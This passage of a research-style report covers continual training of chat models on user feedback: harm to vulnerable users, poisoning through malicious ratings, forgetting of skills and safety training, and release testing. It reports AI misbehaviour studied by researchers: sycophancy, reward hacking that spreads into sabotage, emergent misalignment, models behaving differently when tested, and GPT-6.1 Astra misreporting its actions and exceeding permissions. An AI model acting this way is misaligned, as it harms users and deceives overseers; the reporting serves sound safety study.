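*Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens, 2026) repeated three of the four settings with 11 models of 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. Half of the simulated users were vulnerable. The researchers measured how much more harmful each model's responses were to vulnerable users than to the others.

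In the therapy setting, larger models tended to do less harm. The correlation between size and harm was −0.84, where −1 would mean that harm always fell as size increased. In the advice and politics settings, larger models tended to do more harm, with correlations of +0.81 and +0.72.

To find out why, the researchers gradually made the advice setting more like the therapy one. Larger models were no longer more harmful once the researchers told the chatbot it was a therapist. They became safer than smaller models when the researchers also stated the users' vulnerability explicitly and removed differences in writing style between the two groups. Larger models seem to respond better to an explicit warning, but they also seem better at detecting from a user's tone that the user wants validation.

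Testing the models before training would mostly not have revealed which were at risk. Three of the Qwen models started with no difference between the two groups of users, yet one of them, with 4 billion parameters, ended up more harmful than the two smallest. Most of the seven safety benchmarks also failed to predict the outcome. The main exception was a sycophancy test, which worked well only in the advice setting.

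The training method may also matter. Williams and colleagues selected the ten best and ten worst of 160 conversations, so one harmful response that pleased a user could make up a tenth of the positive examples. Eshuijs and colleagues instead compared five responses to the same prompt, which makes responses the model rarely produces less likely to spread. In the therapy setting, this method protected larger models only if they had already had safety training, and later updates can erode that training even without bad feedback. Two 7-billion-parameter models without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots.

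These users were also simulated, and two language models often disagreed about how satisfied a given user would be. The models were also much smaller than those behind ChatGPT or Composer, so it is unclear which of the two size patterns would hold for those larger models.

### Deliberate poisoning

Users may also make a model worse on purpose. People often cite Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft put on Twitter in March 2016, as an example of this. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* reports that Tay's website promised the chatbot would get smarter the more people chatted with it. Within hours Tay was posting racist messages, and Microsoft soon suspended it.

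It is less clear what Tay learned. Some of the offensive tweets came from users asking it to repeat their words, which requires no training, according to The Hacker News' *Microsoft says It's Deeply Sorry for Racist and Offensive Tweets* (2016). Other tweets were Tay's own, and eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants* describes a progression from parroting such content to generating it. Microsoft blamed a coordinated attack that exploited a vulnerability, but did not disclose what the vulnerability was. Tay shows that a public chatbot attracts people who want to abuse it, but it is weak evidence about what happens when hostile feedback is used to update a model's weights.

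Meta's research chatbot BlenderBot 3 also made offensive and false statements within days of its release in August 2022. Meta collected conversations and ratings from consenting users to train later versions, so the early statements probably came from the original training text or from web pages the chatbot had searched, rather than from users' feedback.

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) studied attackers who can only write prompts and rate the answers, as any user can. The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter model on a mixture of ordinary and malicious ratings. Afterwards, the model was more likely to choose false statements in multiple-choice questions, and it often wrote code with a particular security flaw.

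The effect of the attack depended mainly on the number of malicious ratings, not on their share of the total, so honest users could not simply outvote a few attackers. With a hundred malicious ratings among about 10,000 ordinary ones, the model chose false financial news in 73 per cent of test questions, compared with 34 per cent without any malicious ratings. The researchers suggest that the malicious ratings all push the model in the same direction, while ordinary ratings are mostly about other things and do not counteract them. The attack barely changed the model's score on a short test of general knowledge.

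The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. False facts rarely appeared, and were in only 16 per cent of answers even when half of 10,000 ratings were malicious. The insecure code was an exception, appearing in 60 per cent. Hillel and colleagues used small open models and could not test the safeguards that companies may have. A developer could at least limit how many ratings from one account enter training, although attackers can open several accounts.

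### When a small model improves and when it decays

Honest users can do similar damage by being polite. In the main part of his study, Kongsilp had a model with 600 million parameters shop in a simulated online store. It attempted 30 tasks a day, and every night the software trained an adapter on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp did 115 runs in the shop, the longest lasting a simulated year. The first experiment compared judges over two weeks by scoring the model out of 100 on tasks it had not practised.

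| Who decided what the model learned from | Average score on day 14 |
|---|---|
| Software that knew the true outcome | 63 |
| The user's stated verdict, read without error | 42 |
| The model itself | 27 |
| The model itself, after hearing the user | 23 |
| Nobody (no training) | 14 |

Training on the model's own judgement worked at first, and scores averaged 55 by day 7, but then they fell. In a year-long version where training also used the user's feedback, scores ended at 5, well below where they started. Adapters designed to protect earlier learning did not prevent the decline.

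Kongsilp then used a separate model, which did not change during a run, to score users' reactions. He also made the simulated users more lifelike, so that some would give up politely. One wanted loafers and got nothing, but still thanked the assistant warmly for trying. The scoring model gave that reaction the highest possible score. In three of five runs, the shopping model trained on one to three such failures on the first night, and its own score dropped to between 0 and 3 the next day.

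An improved reader first checked whether the reaction was a clear verdict on the result. It misclassified 1.0 per cent of give-ups and polite complaints as successes, down from 15.8 per cent. Four of the next five runs scored between 53 and 60 on day 14, close to the 63 scored when the true outcome was known. But they fell to between 9 and 22 by day 60, even though at least 90 per cent of their training examples were real successes. Clear approval was rare, so they had only about two examples a day, but Kongsilp does not know whether this caused the decline.

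The first night often determined a run's final score. In seven of the 20 runs that used a separate reader, the model learned from a failed attempt that night, and six of those seven runs ended with a score of 3 or less. Of the other 13, only one ended below 28, and in that run the model never learned from anything.

Reading feedback more accurately did not help when customers could not see the result. In the customer-service test, Kongsilp trained models on the conversations that the improved reader accepted. In 80 per cent of these, the agent had failed but the customer had thanked it. Over 30 days, the share of airline tasks solved by a model with 1.7 billion parameters fell from 25 to 2 per cent. Training it on true successes instead preserved its airline skills but lowered its overall score from 23 to 13 per cent, perhaps because about three quarters of the examples came from the airline.

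These results come from one researcher, whose company funded the work, and from very small models with simulated users. In the shop, the model mostly learned to complete a purchase at all, so the results may not carry over to subtler skills. The comparison between judges is also not quite even, because the model got a second attempt at failed tasks with every judge except the one given the true outcome.

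By contrast, Kleine Buening and colleagues mostly improved benchmark scores by training on real users' messages. But they used a fixed set of conversations, whereas in Kongsilp's runs each night's mistakes affected the next day's attempts, and so what the model could learn from them.

### Warning signs and what to measure

Meta had a warning of this kind with version 12 of its social chat model. *CharacterFlywheel* reports that the reward model scored the new version's answers above the old version's 70.7 per cent of the time on conversations from users, but only 43.7 per cent of the time on internal conversations. The new version had learned to get high scores from the reward model on user conversations, and in the live test its engagement depth fell by 2.9 per cent. Meta now treats a large gap between the two figures, or a figure above 65 per cent, as a warning sign.

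The checklist below combines that rule with signs from the other cases. Several measures are inferences from how each failure stayed hidden, and no study has tested the whole list.

| Warning sign | Measure that reveals it |
|---|---|
| Ratings rise while task success is flat | Success on tasks with checkable results, reported beside the ratings for every version |
| Users approve of work they cannot check | The share of approved answers that turn out to be wrong when an expert or software checks a sample |
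| Effects are concentrated in a few users | Changes in ratings and harmful answers for each group of users, plus identical requests with different user descriptions |
| The model disagrees with users less often | How often it corrects the user in a fixed set of prompts that contain a mistake |
| The reward rises on familiar conversations only | The same reward on conversations from a separate source |
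| The model avoids difficult work | How often it attempts and completes tasks, which also exposed Composer's needless questions |
| Answers get longer, more cheerful or fuller of emoji | How common each feature is in highly rated and poorly rated answers, and in each new version |
| Many ratings push the same claim | Ratings per account and topic, with open questions about that topic before and after training |
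| Testers are uneasy but the figures look good | Written objections, which someone must answer before release |

To measure disagreement, a developer also needs prompts in which the user is right, because a model that contradicted everyone would score perfectly on prompts in which the user is wrong. For an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 80 to 75 per cent in how often the model corrects mistakes, the test needs about 1,100 prompts per version. A company that updates its model every few hours should also compare it with a much older version, because a fall of 0.1 percentage points per update would be too small to detect between consecutive versions but would add up to 5 points after 50 updates.

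## Updating a model without losing skills or safety training

A model can get worse even if every example it trains on is correct. Learning something new changes weights that its older skills also depend on, so an update that teaches Composer a new programming library could make it worse at an old one, or less likely to refuse a dangerous request.

### Two tasks that share a weight

Suppose a tiny model has two weights, a and b, both equal to 1. On an old task its output is a + b, and the right answer is 2. On a new task its output is a alone, and the right answer is 3. Training on the new task raises a to 3 and leaves b at 1, because b doesn't affect the new output. The model now gets the new task right but outputs 4 on the old one.

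This forgetting was avoidable, since a = 3 and b = −1 would solve both tasks. But the training data contained nothing from the old task, so nothing pushed b down. A large model has billions of weights and probably many settings that suit both old and new tasks, but it is hard to get training to end at one of them.

A single set of weights can't always satisfy every user. If two companies use different names for the same function, one model can't give each company its own name in response to identical prompts. Restricting how much a model changes also limits what it can learn. In *Retaining by Doing* (Chen, Razin and colleagues, 2025), a low learning rate reduced forgetting in models trained on fixed examples, but the models did not reach the same performance on the new task even with more training.

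### How the remedies work

The most direct remedy is replay, which mixes old examples into the new training data. In the tiny model, training on both tasks together leads to a = 3 and b = −1. Alssum, Itani and colleagues (2025), in *Unforgotten Safety*, adapted two refinements of replay to language models. One of them, A-GEM, uses the stored examples only as a check. If the next update would raise the loss on them, the software removes the harmful part:

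corrected gradient = g − (g · h ÷ |h|²) × h

Here g is the gradient on the new data, h is the gradient on the stored examples, and the dot means multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results. In the tiny model, this turns an update to a alone into equal and opposite changes to a and b, which keeps their sum close to 2. Dark Experience Replay (DER) also stores the raw scores the old model gave each possible token, and penalises the new model for departing from them.

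A developer who no longer has the old data can penalise changes to the weights that mattered most for it. Elastic weight consolidation (EWC) minimises

loss on new data + (λ ÷ 2) × Σ importance × (weight − old weight)²

where importance measures how sensitive the old task's loss is to a weight, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. If the penalty on a is as strong as the error on the new task, training stops halfway, at a = 2. The model then answers 2 instead of 3 on the new task and 3 instead of 2 on the old one. EWC considers each weight separately, so it cannot discover that lowering b would make up for raising a.

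Other methods limit changes in behaviour and let the weights move freely. A common measure of such drift is the KL divergence, the kind of sum that the Microsoft researchers minimised to train lessons into a model:

drift = average over prompts of Σ p_old(answer) × ln(p_old(answer) ÷ p_new(answer))

Learning without Forgetting (LwF) does something similar with the model's internal signals, and penalises changes in its last hidden layer on the new data.

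Model merging happens after training. MagMax, for example, calculates how far each weight moved from its original value in each stage of training and keeps the largest change.

### Why reinforcement learning forgets less

The training method also affects how much a model forgets. Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, trained a Qwen model with 3 billion parameters on mathematics, science questions and tool use. For each task they compared supervised finetuning with reinforcement learning that rewarded only success, training dozens of versions with different settings. They tested the models on six benchmarks of unrelated abilities, including general knowledge and programming. With reinforcement learning, scores on these benchmarks hardly changed as the new skill improved. Supervised finetuning reached similar performance on the new tasks only by losing old skills, and the losses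 were largest when the new task was mathematics.

To find out what determines forgetting, the researchers used a small network so that they could repeat the experiment many times. They trained it to recognise items of clothing and to tell even digits from odd ones, accepting any even digit as the answer for an even one. They then trained it further on the digits alone and measured how much it forgot about clothing. Drift on the digits, measured by the formula above, predicted this forgetting with an R² of 0.96, where 1 is a perfect fit. Measures of how far the weights had moved had an R² of only 0.34 to 0.58. For the language models, drift on the new task had an R² of 0.71, which is weaker but still useful because a developer can measure drift without any old data.

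Reinforcement learning drifts less than supervised training because it starts from answers the model already gives. Suppose a model gives two right answers to a question with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and wrong answers the other 0.6 of the time. Reinforcement learning can remove the wrong answers and keep the right ones in proportion, at 0.75 and 0.25. Supervised training only on examples of the less likely right answer would push its probability from 0.1 towards 1. Both models would then always be right, but the second would have changed much more. Shenfeld and colleagues prove that, under simplifying conditions, reinforcement learning with a reward of 0 or 1 ends at the model closest to the starting one among those that always answer correctly.

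If small drift is the cause, supervised training should also cause little forgetting when its examples stay close to the old model's behaviour. The researchers tested this in the digit experiment by finding the set of correct labels that required the least drift. Supervised training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning did. They also found that a method that reinforced only the model's own correct answers, without learning from its failures, kept old skills about as well as ordinary reinforcement learning.

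Chen and colleagues independently reached a similar conclusion with Llama and Qwen models of up to 8 billion parameters. Reinforcement learning still caused less forgetting after they removed its explicit penalty on drift, except in one combination of model and task, so the on-policy data mattered more than the penalty. Having the model write new examples at the start of each pass through the data was enough to reduce forgetting substantially, but examples it wrote only once, before training, did not prevent forgetting.

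This is encouraging for Cursor, which trains Composer almost entirely on fresh reactions to the current version. But both studies used rewards that software could check. Small drift protects old skills only if the new behaviour is worth learning, and users' reactions are a less reliable guide to whether it is. Shenfeld and colleagues also note that nobody has tested their rule on frontier models, and that they do not know why drift on a new task damages performance on old ones.

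### Learning from a hint without forgetting

A developer who has only a set of good examples lacks the reward that reinforcement learning needs. In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) train a model on-policy from such examples, using a method much like the hindsight learning described earlier. Here the hint is an expert's example instead of a user's reply, and the copy of the model given the hint acts as the teacher.

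In a test of tool use, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model chose the right tool for 42 per cent of requests without an example and for all of them with one. The model given an example, which serves as the teacher in self-distillation, also drifted less from the original model's behaviour than a model finetuned on the same examples (0.68 against 1.26). The researchers then trained one model on science questions, tool use and medical reasoning in turn. With self-distillation, it kept each skill while learning the next, but with ordinary finetuning, each skill declined once training moved on to another.

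The method also taught facts. The researchers used Wikipedia articles about natural disasters in 2025, which the model had not seen in pretraining.

| Method | Fully correct answers | Correct answers to indirect questions |
|---|---|---|
| Training on the articles | 9% | 7% |
| Finetuning on questions and answers | 80% | 80% |
| Self-distillation | 89% | 98% |
| The right article in the context | 91% | 100% |

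As with SEAL, training on the bare text taught the model very little. Looking up the article still worked best, though in this test the software always found the right one.

Self-distillation took about 2.5 times as much computation as ordinary finetuning and four times as long, because the model has to generate answers during training. Its results depend on how well the model learns from examples in its context. A 3-billion-parameter model did worse with self-distillation than with ordinary finetuning, while a 14-billion-parameter model did seven points better. Self-distillation did not eliminate forgetting.

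*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a model that learned programming from feedback. Self-distillation balanced learning and retention better than GRPO, the older reinforcement learning method. The model learned less and forgot more when it was trained on the teacher's answers as fixed examples.

On-policy training can still damage a skill. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (Kaur, Ri and colleagues, 2026) applied self-distillation to five models that reason at length before answering, and gave the teacher full solutions to mathematics problems. Each model's average accuracy across three mathematics competitions fell. The smallest model, with 1.7 billion parameters, dropped from 37.2 to 30.8 per cent, and an 8-billion-parameter model dropped from 63.5 to 57.8 per cent. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo model lost less than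 one percentage point.

The likely reason is that a teacher model that has the solution does not need to reconsider its approach. Words such as "wait" and "maybe" often mark places where a reasoning model reconsiders. The teacher gave these words a lower probability, and the trained models used them less. When answers were limited to 4,000 or 8,000 tokens, the trained models did as well as before or better, because they wasted fewer words. With more than 30,000 tokens available, they did worse than the original models, which could use the extra length to find and correct their mistakes. Giving the teacher only the final answer did less harm.

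Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues had found that self-distillation raised an Olmo reasoning model's accuracy on medical questions from 31.2 to 43.7 per cent. This is compatible with Kaur and colleagues' results, because the medical answers averaged under 5,000 tokens. Together, the two results suggest that a developer should test an updated model on the longest tasks it performs. Hindsight learning may cause less of this damage, because a user's complaint contains much less information than a full solution. However, Kaur and colleagues studied mathematics and number puzzles, not conversations with users.

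### Safety training can be forgotten too

Post-training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, and later training can weaken that tendency. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!* (2023), Qi, Zeng and colleagues showed that as few as ten harmful examples could undo much of a model's safety training, and that ordinary, harmless data sets could also weaken it.

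Alssum and colleagues tested whether the remedies for forgetting would help preserve safety training. They first safety-trained Llama 2 7B on 10,000 examples, then trained adapters on 5,000 school mathematics problems. The table shows how often the model then complied with harmful requests, averaged over three sets of requests. The last column gives the results when harmful examples replaced a tenth of the mathematics data.

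| Method | Complied after harmless training | Mathematics problems solved | Complied after 10% harmful data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary finetuning | 66.0% | 24.8% | 76.7% |
| EWC | 44.8% | 23.8% | not tested |
| MagMax | 16.0% | 22.8% | not tested |
| LwF | 2.7% | 20.4% | 2.7% |
| A-GEM | 0.9% | 22.6% | 16.6% |
| DER | 0.5% | 22.0% | 2.3% |

Replay worked best and needed little data. After training on partly harmful data, the compliance rate with DER, a replay method, was 2.3 per cent with 250 stored safety examples and 3.5 per cent with only 50. LwF, which stores no examples, looks almost as good in the table, but its compliance rate reached 55.6 per cent when a fifth of the training examples were harmful. DER's rate was only 4.8 per cent even when 30 per cent of the examples were harmful.

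The protection made the model overcautious about harmless requests that sound dangerous, such as how to kill a process on a computer. After training on the partly harmful data, the model refused 14.4 per cent of such requests with DER, compared with 3.0 per cent with LwF and 1.3 per cent with ordinary finetuning.

### Leaving out the examples that do most damage

Replay requires a developer to keep suitable safety examples. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tried to avoid this requirement by choosing which new examples to train on (*Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*). They measured the size of each example's gradient, which is large when the model's own answer would differ greatly from the one in the data. Training on the 20% of examples with the largest gradients damaged safety most, so their method uses the 20% whose gradients are closest to the median size.

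Three models were trained first on general instructions, then on mathematics, then on medical questions, and finally on reading comprehension. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests, averaged over the four stages.

| Training method | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| All examples | 36.7% | 44.2% | 16.6% |
| A random fifth | 31.1% | 31.9% | 11.8% |
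| All examples, with a KL penalty | 33.5% | 43.6% | 17.8% |
| All examples, with EWC | 17.4% | 40.2% | 14.1% |
| Fifth with medium gradients | 10.2% | 18.3% | 6.0% |

Training on less data does some good by itself, so the comparison with a random fifth is important. Selection clearly does more, though the rates varied widely between stages and selection adds about 51 per cent to the computation. EWC helped Llama slightly in this test, although Bach and colleagues write that it made the model less safe. It did worse than ordinary training only on another set of attacks, HarmBench, where the rate was 31.0 per cent with EWC, 27.8 per cent with ordinary training and 5.0 per cent with selection.

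*RL's Razor* found that drift predicts the loss of skills, but the KL penalty barely helped, possibly because a model's answers to harmless questions reveal little about how it would respond to harmful ones.

The researchers found that large gradients often came from tasks with very short answers, where the model would normally write more. Alssum and colleagues' results don't fit this explanation well. Training on film reviews, where the answer is a positive or negative label, left compliance at 6.2 per cent, compared with 66 per cent after training on mathematics. The models and safety training differed, so the cause remains uncertain.

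In continual updating, this kind of selection may remove useful corrections, such as the new function name, along with the harmful examples. A correction contradicts what the model would have said, so it tends to produce the large gradients that the filter removes.

### Narrow training with broad effects

An update can also make a model behave badly on subjects unrelated to its training data. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues finetuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which the assistant wrote code with security flaws and did not tell the user. The model then gave harmful or hostile answers to unrelated questions, such as that AI should enslave humans. It did so about 20 per cent of the time on a selected set of questions. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class, which suggests that the model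 had learned something about the assistant's intentions as well as about code.

OpenAI researchers offered an explanation in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). They found patterns in the model's internal activity that corresponded to kinds of character, including a toxic one that became more active after the narrow training. Artificially strengthening that pattern made the model misbehave, and weakening it reduced the misbehaviour. On this account, pretraining teaches a model many characters, and training on bad examples makes the model more likely to act like one of the worse ones. Training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour.

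Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) describes a case closer to what could happen when a model is continually updated from user feedback. The researchers gave a model information about ways to cheat, then trained it with reinforcement learning on programming tasks from the company's own training. The model learned to cheat, and it began to sabotage work and cooperate with malicious users. Safety training with ordinary chat prompts made it behave well in chats, but it still misbehaved when it carried out longer tasks. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable largely kept the cheating from leading to other misbehavior, presumably because cheating then no longer implied bad character.

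If this carries over to training on user feedback, a flaw like the one that led Composer to learn to make invalid tool calls could affect other behavior too. It also means that a developer who replays old safety examples should include examples from the kinds of work the model now does, since examples from chats alone may preserve safe behavior only in chats.

### Guaranteed limits on an update

All of these methods can fail without warning. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to calculate in advance how far the weights can move before an old skill might suffer. Suppose we allow an error of at most 0.2 in the tiny model's old answer. If a and b each stay between 0.9 and 1.1, their sum stays between 1.8 and 2.2. Software can therefore accept any update and move each weight outside its range back to the nearest edge.

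For a real network, the method passes such ranges through each layer to find the worst possible output and searches for the largest ranges that still meet the requirement. The guarantee holds for any new data, training method or number of updates, as long as the software enforces the ranges at each update.

A guarantee about average accuracy needs a safety margin, because the developer can test only a sample of cases. With N independent test cases and an accepted risk β of being wrong, the margin is

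√(ln(1 ÷ β) ÷ (2N))

At a risk of 5 per cent, the margin is 3.9 percentage points with 1,000 cases and 1.2 with 10,000. It applies to cases like those in the test, not to prompts that an attacker designs to be unusual.

Keeping the weights within a fixed range may leave the model little room to learn. In the tiny example, the new task needs a = 3, but the range stops at 1.1, so the solution that would serve both tasks lies outside the permitted region. In an experiment with handwritten digits, accuracy on a second task was only 20 per cent with the basic method. It rose to 73 per cent when the researchers used examples from the second task to decide which weights should have room to move. A company that updates its model from user feedback may not have such examples, because it does not know in advance what its users will teach the model.

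Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues tested the method on small image networks and on the last layer of a larger one. For text, they trained a single layer to classify hate speech or sentiment from the fixed output of a language model. They obtained useful guarantees in these tests, but the calculated ranges become looser as networks get deeper and wider, and the early layers may end up with almost no freedom to change. Nobody has yet shown a useful guarantee of this kind for all the weights of a large language model.

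### From one update to hundreds

Most of the experiments on forgetting involved one round of training, or three or four in sequence, on models with at most 14 billion parameters. Cursor's cycle could produce 1,000 updates in seven months, and Composer is far larger than any of these models.

In Kongsilp's simulated year of nightly training, the longest sequence of updates described here, the shopping model got worse. That model was very small and learned partly from its own mistaken judgements, so the decline may have come more from bad data than from forgetting. Meta's social chat model is more reassuring because it improved over 15 generations, but Meta had weeks to prepare and test each version.

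The total drift from many small updates depends on whether they push the weights in the same direction. For small changes, KL drift grows roughly with the square of the distance the weights have moved. Suppose each update causes a drift of 0.0001, too little to notice. If 100 updates push in unrelated directions, the total drift is about 0.01. If they all push in the same direction, the weights move 100 times as far as in a single update, and the drift is 10,000 times as large, or about 1. That is close to the 1.26 that Shenfeld and colleagues measured after ordinary finetuning on tool use. User feedback could well push in the same direction for months, since many of the users and their tastes stay the same.

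On-policy training keeps each version close to the one before it, but small changes can add up, and the hundredth version may differ greatly from the first. A developer can prevent some of this drift by training the model on answers from a fixed older version or penalising departures from that version. Someone then has to keep checking which of the old answers are still right, because a model that preserves all of them will also preserve outdated ones, such as those that use old function names.

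## Testing and regulating models that change often

Testing is one part of Cursor's five-hour cycle, so a test that every version must pass can take an hour or two at most. Many tests are much quicker. A model with 32 billion active parameters needs about 1.3 × 10^17 FLOP to answer 1,000 prompts with 2,000 tokens each. Sixteen chips like those used for DeepSeek-V3 could do this in about three minutes, even at 5 per cent utilisation. Tests take longer when experts have to invent attacks or read what the model did, or when the model has to work on one task for hours. The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI suggests at least 20 working days for most evaluations of serious risks.

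Some developers also choose to wait before using new models. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, Anthropic promised in November 2026 to wait 14 days before using a new frontier model for research on more capable successors, and wants Congress to make every frontier developer wait 60 to 90 days. An emergency stop can take hours. On 20 September 2026, an OpenAI research model that was supposed to be offline reached a public chatbot during training. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* reports that the monitoring system raised an alert after 15 minutes, and that the training run stopped about two and a half hours later.

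| Step | Time | Five-hour cycles in that time |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 short prompts graded by software | minutes | less than 1 |
| Stopping OpenAI's training run after the alert | 2.5 hours | half of 1 |
| Rolling back GPT-4o in 2025 | about 24 hours | 5 |
| Meta's live test of each social chat model | 1 week | 34 |
| Anthropic's waiting period | 14 days | 67 |
| Evaluation under the EU's Code of Practice | 20 working days | 134 |
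| Waiting period Anthropic proposes to Congress | 60 to 90 days | 288 to 432 |

By the time outside experts finish evaluating one version, users could be using one that is 134 updates newer. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues write that without a guarantee about what an update can do, nobody can deploy the updated model in a safety-critical setting until it has been completely re-evaluated, which is often too slow or expensive. Requiring a full evaluation of every version would in effect forbid updating a model every five hours. The alternative is to test some versions thoroughly and find out how far the results apply to the versions in between.

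### Changes too small to see

Suppose a model gives a harmful answer to 1 per cent of a certain kind of prompt, and each update raises this by 0.05 percentage points. In a test of 1,000 prompts, the developer expects 10 failures before the update and 10.5 after it. Chance alone typically moves the count by about three, since

standard deviation = √(1,000 × 0.01 × 0.99) ≈ 3.1

so the test has almost no chance of revealing the change. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting it, the developer would need more than 600,000 prompts for each version. But after 60 updates, which take twelve and a half days, the failure rate has risen by 3 points to 4 per cent. The same 1,000 prompts now produce about 40 failures instead of 10, a difference far too large to blame on chance. The developer sees it only by comparing the new version with the one from two weeks ago.

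Frequent testing also produces false alarms. Suppose a very large test has shown that the old version fails 1 per cent of the time, and the developer sets an alarm to go off if a new version fails at least 16 times in 1,000. A version that is no worse will set it off just under 5 per cent of the time. With 34 versions a week, this test alone would produce nearly two false alarms a week, and ten such tests would produce about 17. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms will probably start to ignore them.

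Raising the alarm to 20 failures reduces false alarms to about one every nine weeks, but then the test has only a 53 per cent chance of catching a version whose failure rate has doubled to 2 per cent. A better method is to keep the alarm at 16, repeat any failed test with 1,000 fresh prompts, and call someone only if both tests fail. False alarms then fall to about one every three months, and the chance of catching the doubled failure rate is about 71 per cent per version. This adds about two tests a week.

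A model can pass every test and still cause rare harms. If it fails none of n prompts, the developer can be 95 per cent confident only that its failure rate is below about 3 ÷ n, or 0.3 per cent for 1,000 prompts. At that rate, a service like Cursor Tab, with 400 million requests a day, would fail 1.2 million times a day.

### A testing routine

Developers could run quick tests on every version and slower tests on a few. No company has published evidence that this combination works for a continually updated language model, but each part addresses a problem that has already come up.

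The developer runs the quick tests on every checkpoint. They cover refusals, basic skills, errors in tool calls and how often the model attempts the task it is given. The developer should draw the prompts from a large private pool. If it uses the same 1,000 prompts to decide every release, it will keep the versions that happen to do well on those prompts, and after some months the score will overstate how good the model is.

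Full tests, including long tasks and expert attacks, take place at a fixed interval, such as once a week, or sooner if the model has drifted too far from the last version that passed them. Drift here is the KL divergence described earlier. Suppose the limit is 0.05 and each update causes a drift of 0.0001. If the updates push in unrelated directions, the model reaches the limit after about 500 of them, or 15 weeks, so the weekly test comes first. If they all push in the same direction, the model reaches the limit after about 22 updates, or less than five days, and the full tests take place early. The prompts for measuring drift should include dangerous requests as well as harmless ones.

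The new version then goes to a small share of users first. If a service handles a million requests an hour, sending 1 per cent of them to the new version for an hour tests it on 10,000 requests. That is enough to expose a fault that affects one request in 1,000, but probably not one that affects one in 50,000. Longer stages reveal more faults, but they conflict with Cursor's need for feedback on its newest version, because 99 per cent of the feedback concerns the previous version while the new one handles only 1 per cent of requests.

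When something goes wrong, the developer needs a fully tested checkpoint ready to load. Loading it can be quick, as it is at Cursor, but deciding to do so usually takes longer. The developer must also set aside the training data collected from the faulty version. If users liked the fault, as many liked GPT-4o's flattery, training on their reactions would bring it back within a few cycles.

Each update needs to be compared with a reference version that stays fixed until a new one has passed the full tests and a named person has approved the change. If each week's failure rate only had to be within half a percentage point of the previous week's, the rate could rise by 26 points in a year without breaking the rule.

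Tests are less reliable when models can recognise them, because the models may behave better in a test than in use. In his November 2026 post on loss, OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki says he expects models to become more aware of evaluations as they improve. Developers should therefore also check a sample of real conversations, where users permit it.

A mathematical guarantee could replace some of these tests. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues extend their method to a series of updates by calculating a safe region of weights for each earlier task and keeping the model inside the overlap of all the regions. Any version in the overlap is safe for those tasks, so it doesn't need to be retested on them. But each added task can only shrink the overlap, so the model has less and less room to learn.

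### OpenAI stops GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October 2026, but shelved the release on 28 September. *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns* (Rai, 2026) reports that the model did not always accurately disclose what it had done, and that it tended to go beyond the tasks it had permission for without checking back. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not quite met the standard in either respect.

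According to Mint, the model had also become less likely to give up when a task became difficult, an improvement OpenAI had to weigh against the risk of unauthorised actions. A model that tries harder to finish a job has more chances to go beyond its instructions. A single overall score might have hidden this problem, because the gain in persistence could have offset the loss in safety. OpenAI also compared the model with its predecessor, and the Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that it did worse in two safety evaluations.

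This is good evidence that a release gate can stop a commercially important model. OpenAI made the decision a day before its annual developer conference, whereas in 2025 it had released the flattering GPT-4o despite its own testers' doubts. It is weaker evidence about how strict the gate is. OpenAI chose the tests and decided what counted as passing, and press reports do not name the two evaluations. The company was also under scrutiny after several incidents that summer, so it may have been more cautious than usual. The gate also controlled only the release, and the model that got online on 20 September was a different one that was still in training.

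The delay may have been short. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, mentions a GPT-6.2 Astra among the models in the loss figures OpenAI published on 22 November, and lists it separately from the company's unreleased model.

The same fault would have been harder to catch in a model that changed every few hours. Suppose, for illustration, that the training for persistence had raised the rate of unauthorised actions from 2 to 5 per cent. If this happened in one big release, a test with 1,000 tasks would clearly show the increase. If it were spread evenly over 60 updates, each would add only 0.05 percentage points, and every version would pass a comparison with the one before.

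### Do fast cycles make models safer?

A developer that can retrain a model in five hours can also repair it in that time. Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues say that models in critical fields must be updated regularly to be deployed safely, because new vulnerabilities appear and the conditions of use change. Small updates are also easier to diagnose. OpenAI's faulty GPT-4o update combined several changes, and it is still uncertain how much each contributed to the problem.

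But more updates also mean more opportunities to introduce a fault. A rough measure of the result is

faulty hours per week = updates per week × chance of a fault × (hours to notice + hours to repair)

The numbers below are invented and are based on the assumption that a large update is 30 times as likely to contain a serious fault as a small one.

| Developer | Updates per week | Chance of a fault | Hours to notice | Hours to repair | Faulty hours per week |
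|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow, waits for the next version | 0.2 | 30% | 24 | 840 | 52 |
| Slow, rolls back | 0.2 | 30% | 24 | 24 | 2.9 |
| Fast | 34 | 1% | 24 | 5 | 9.9 |
| Fast, notices quickly | 34 | 1% | 2 | 5 | 2.4 |

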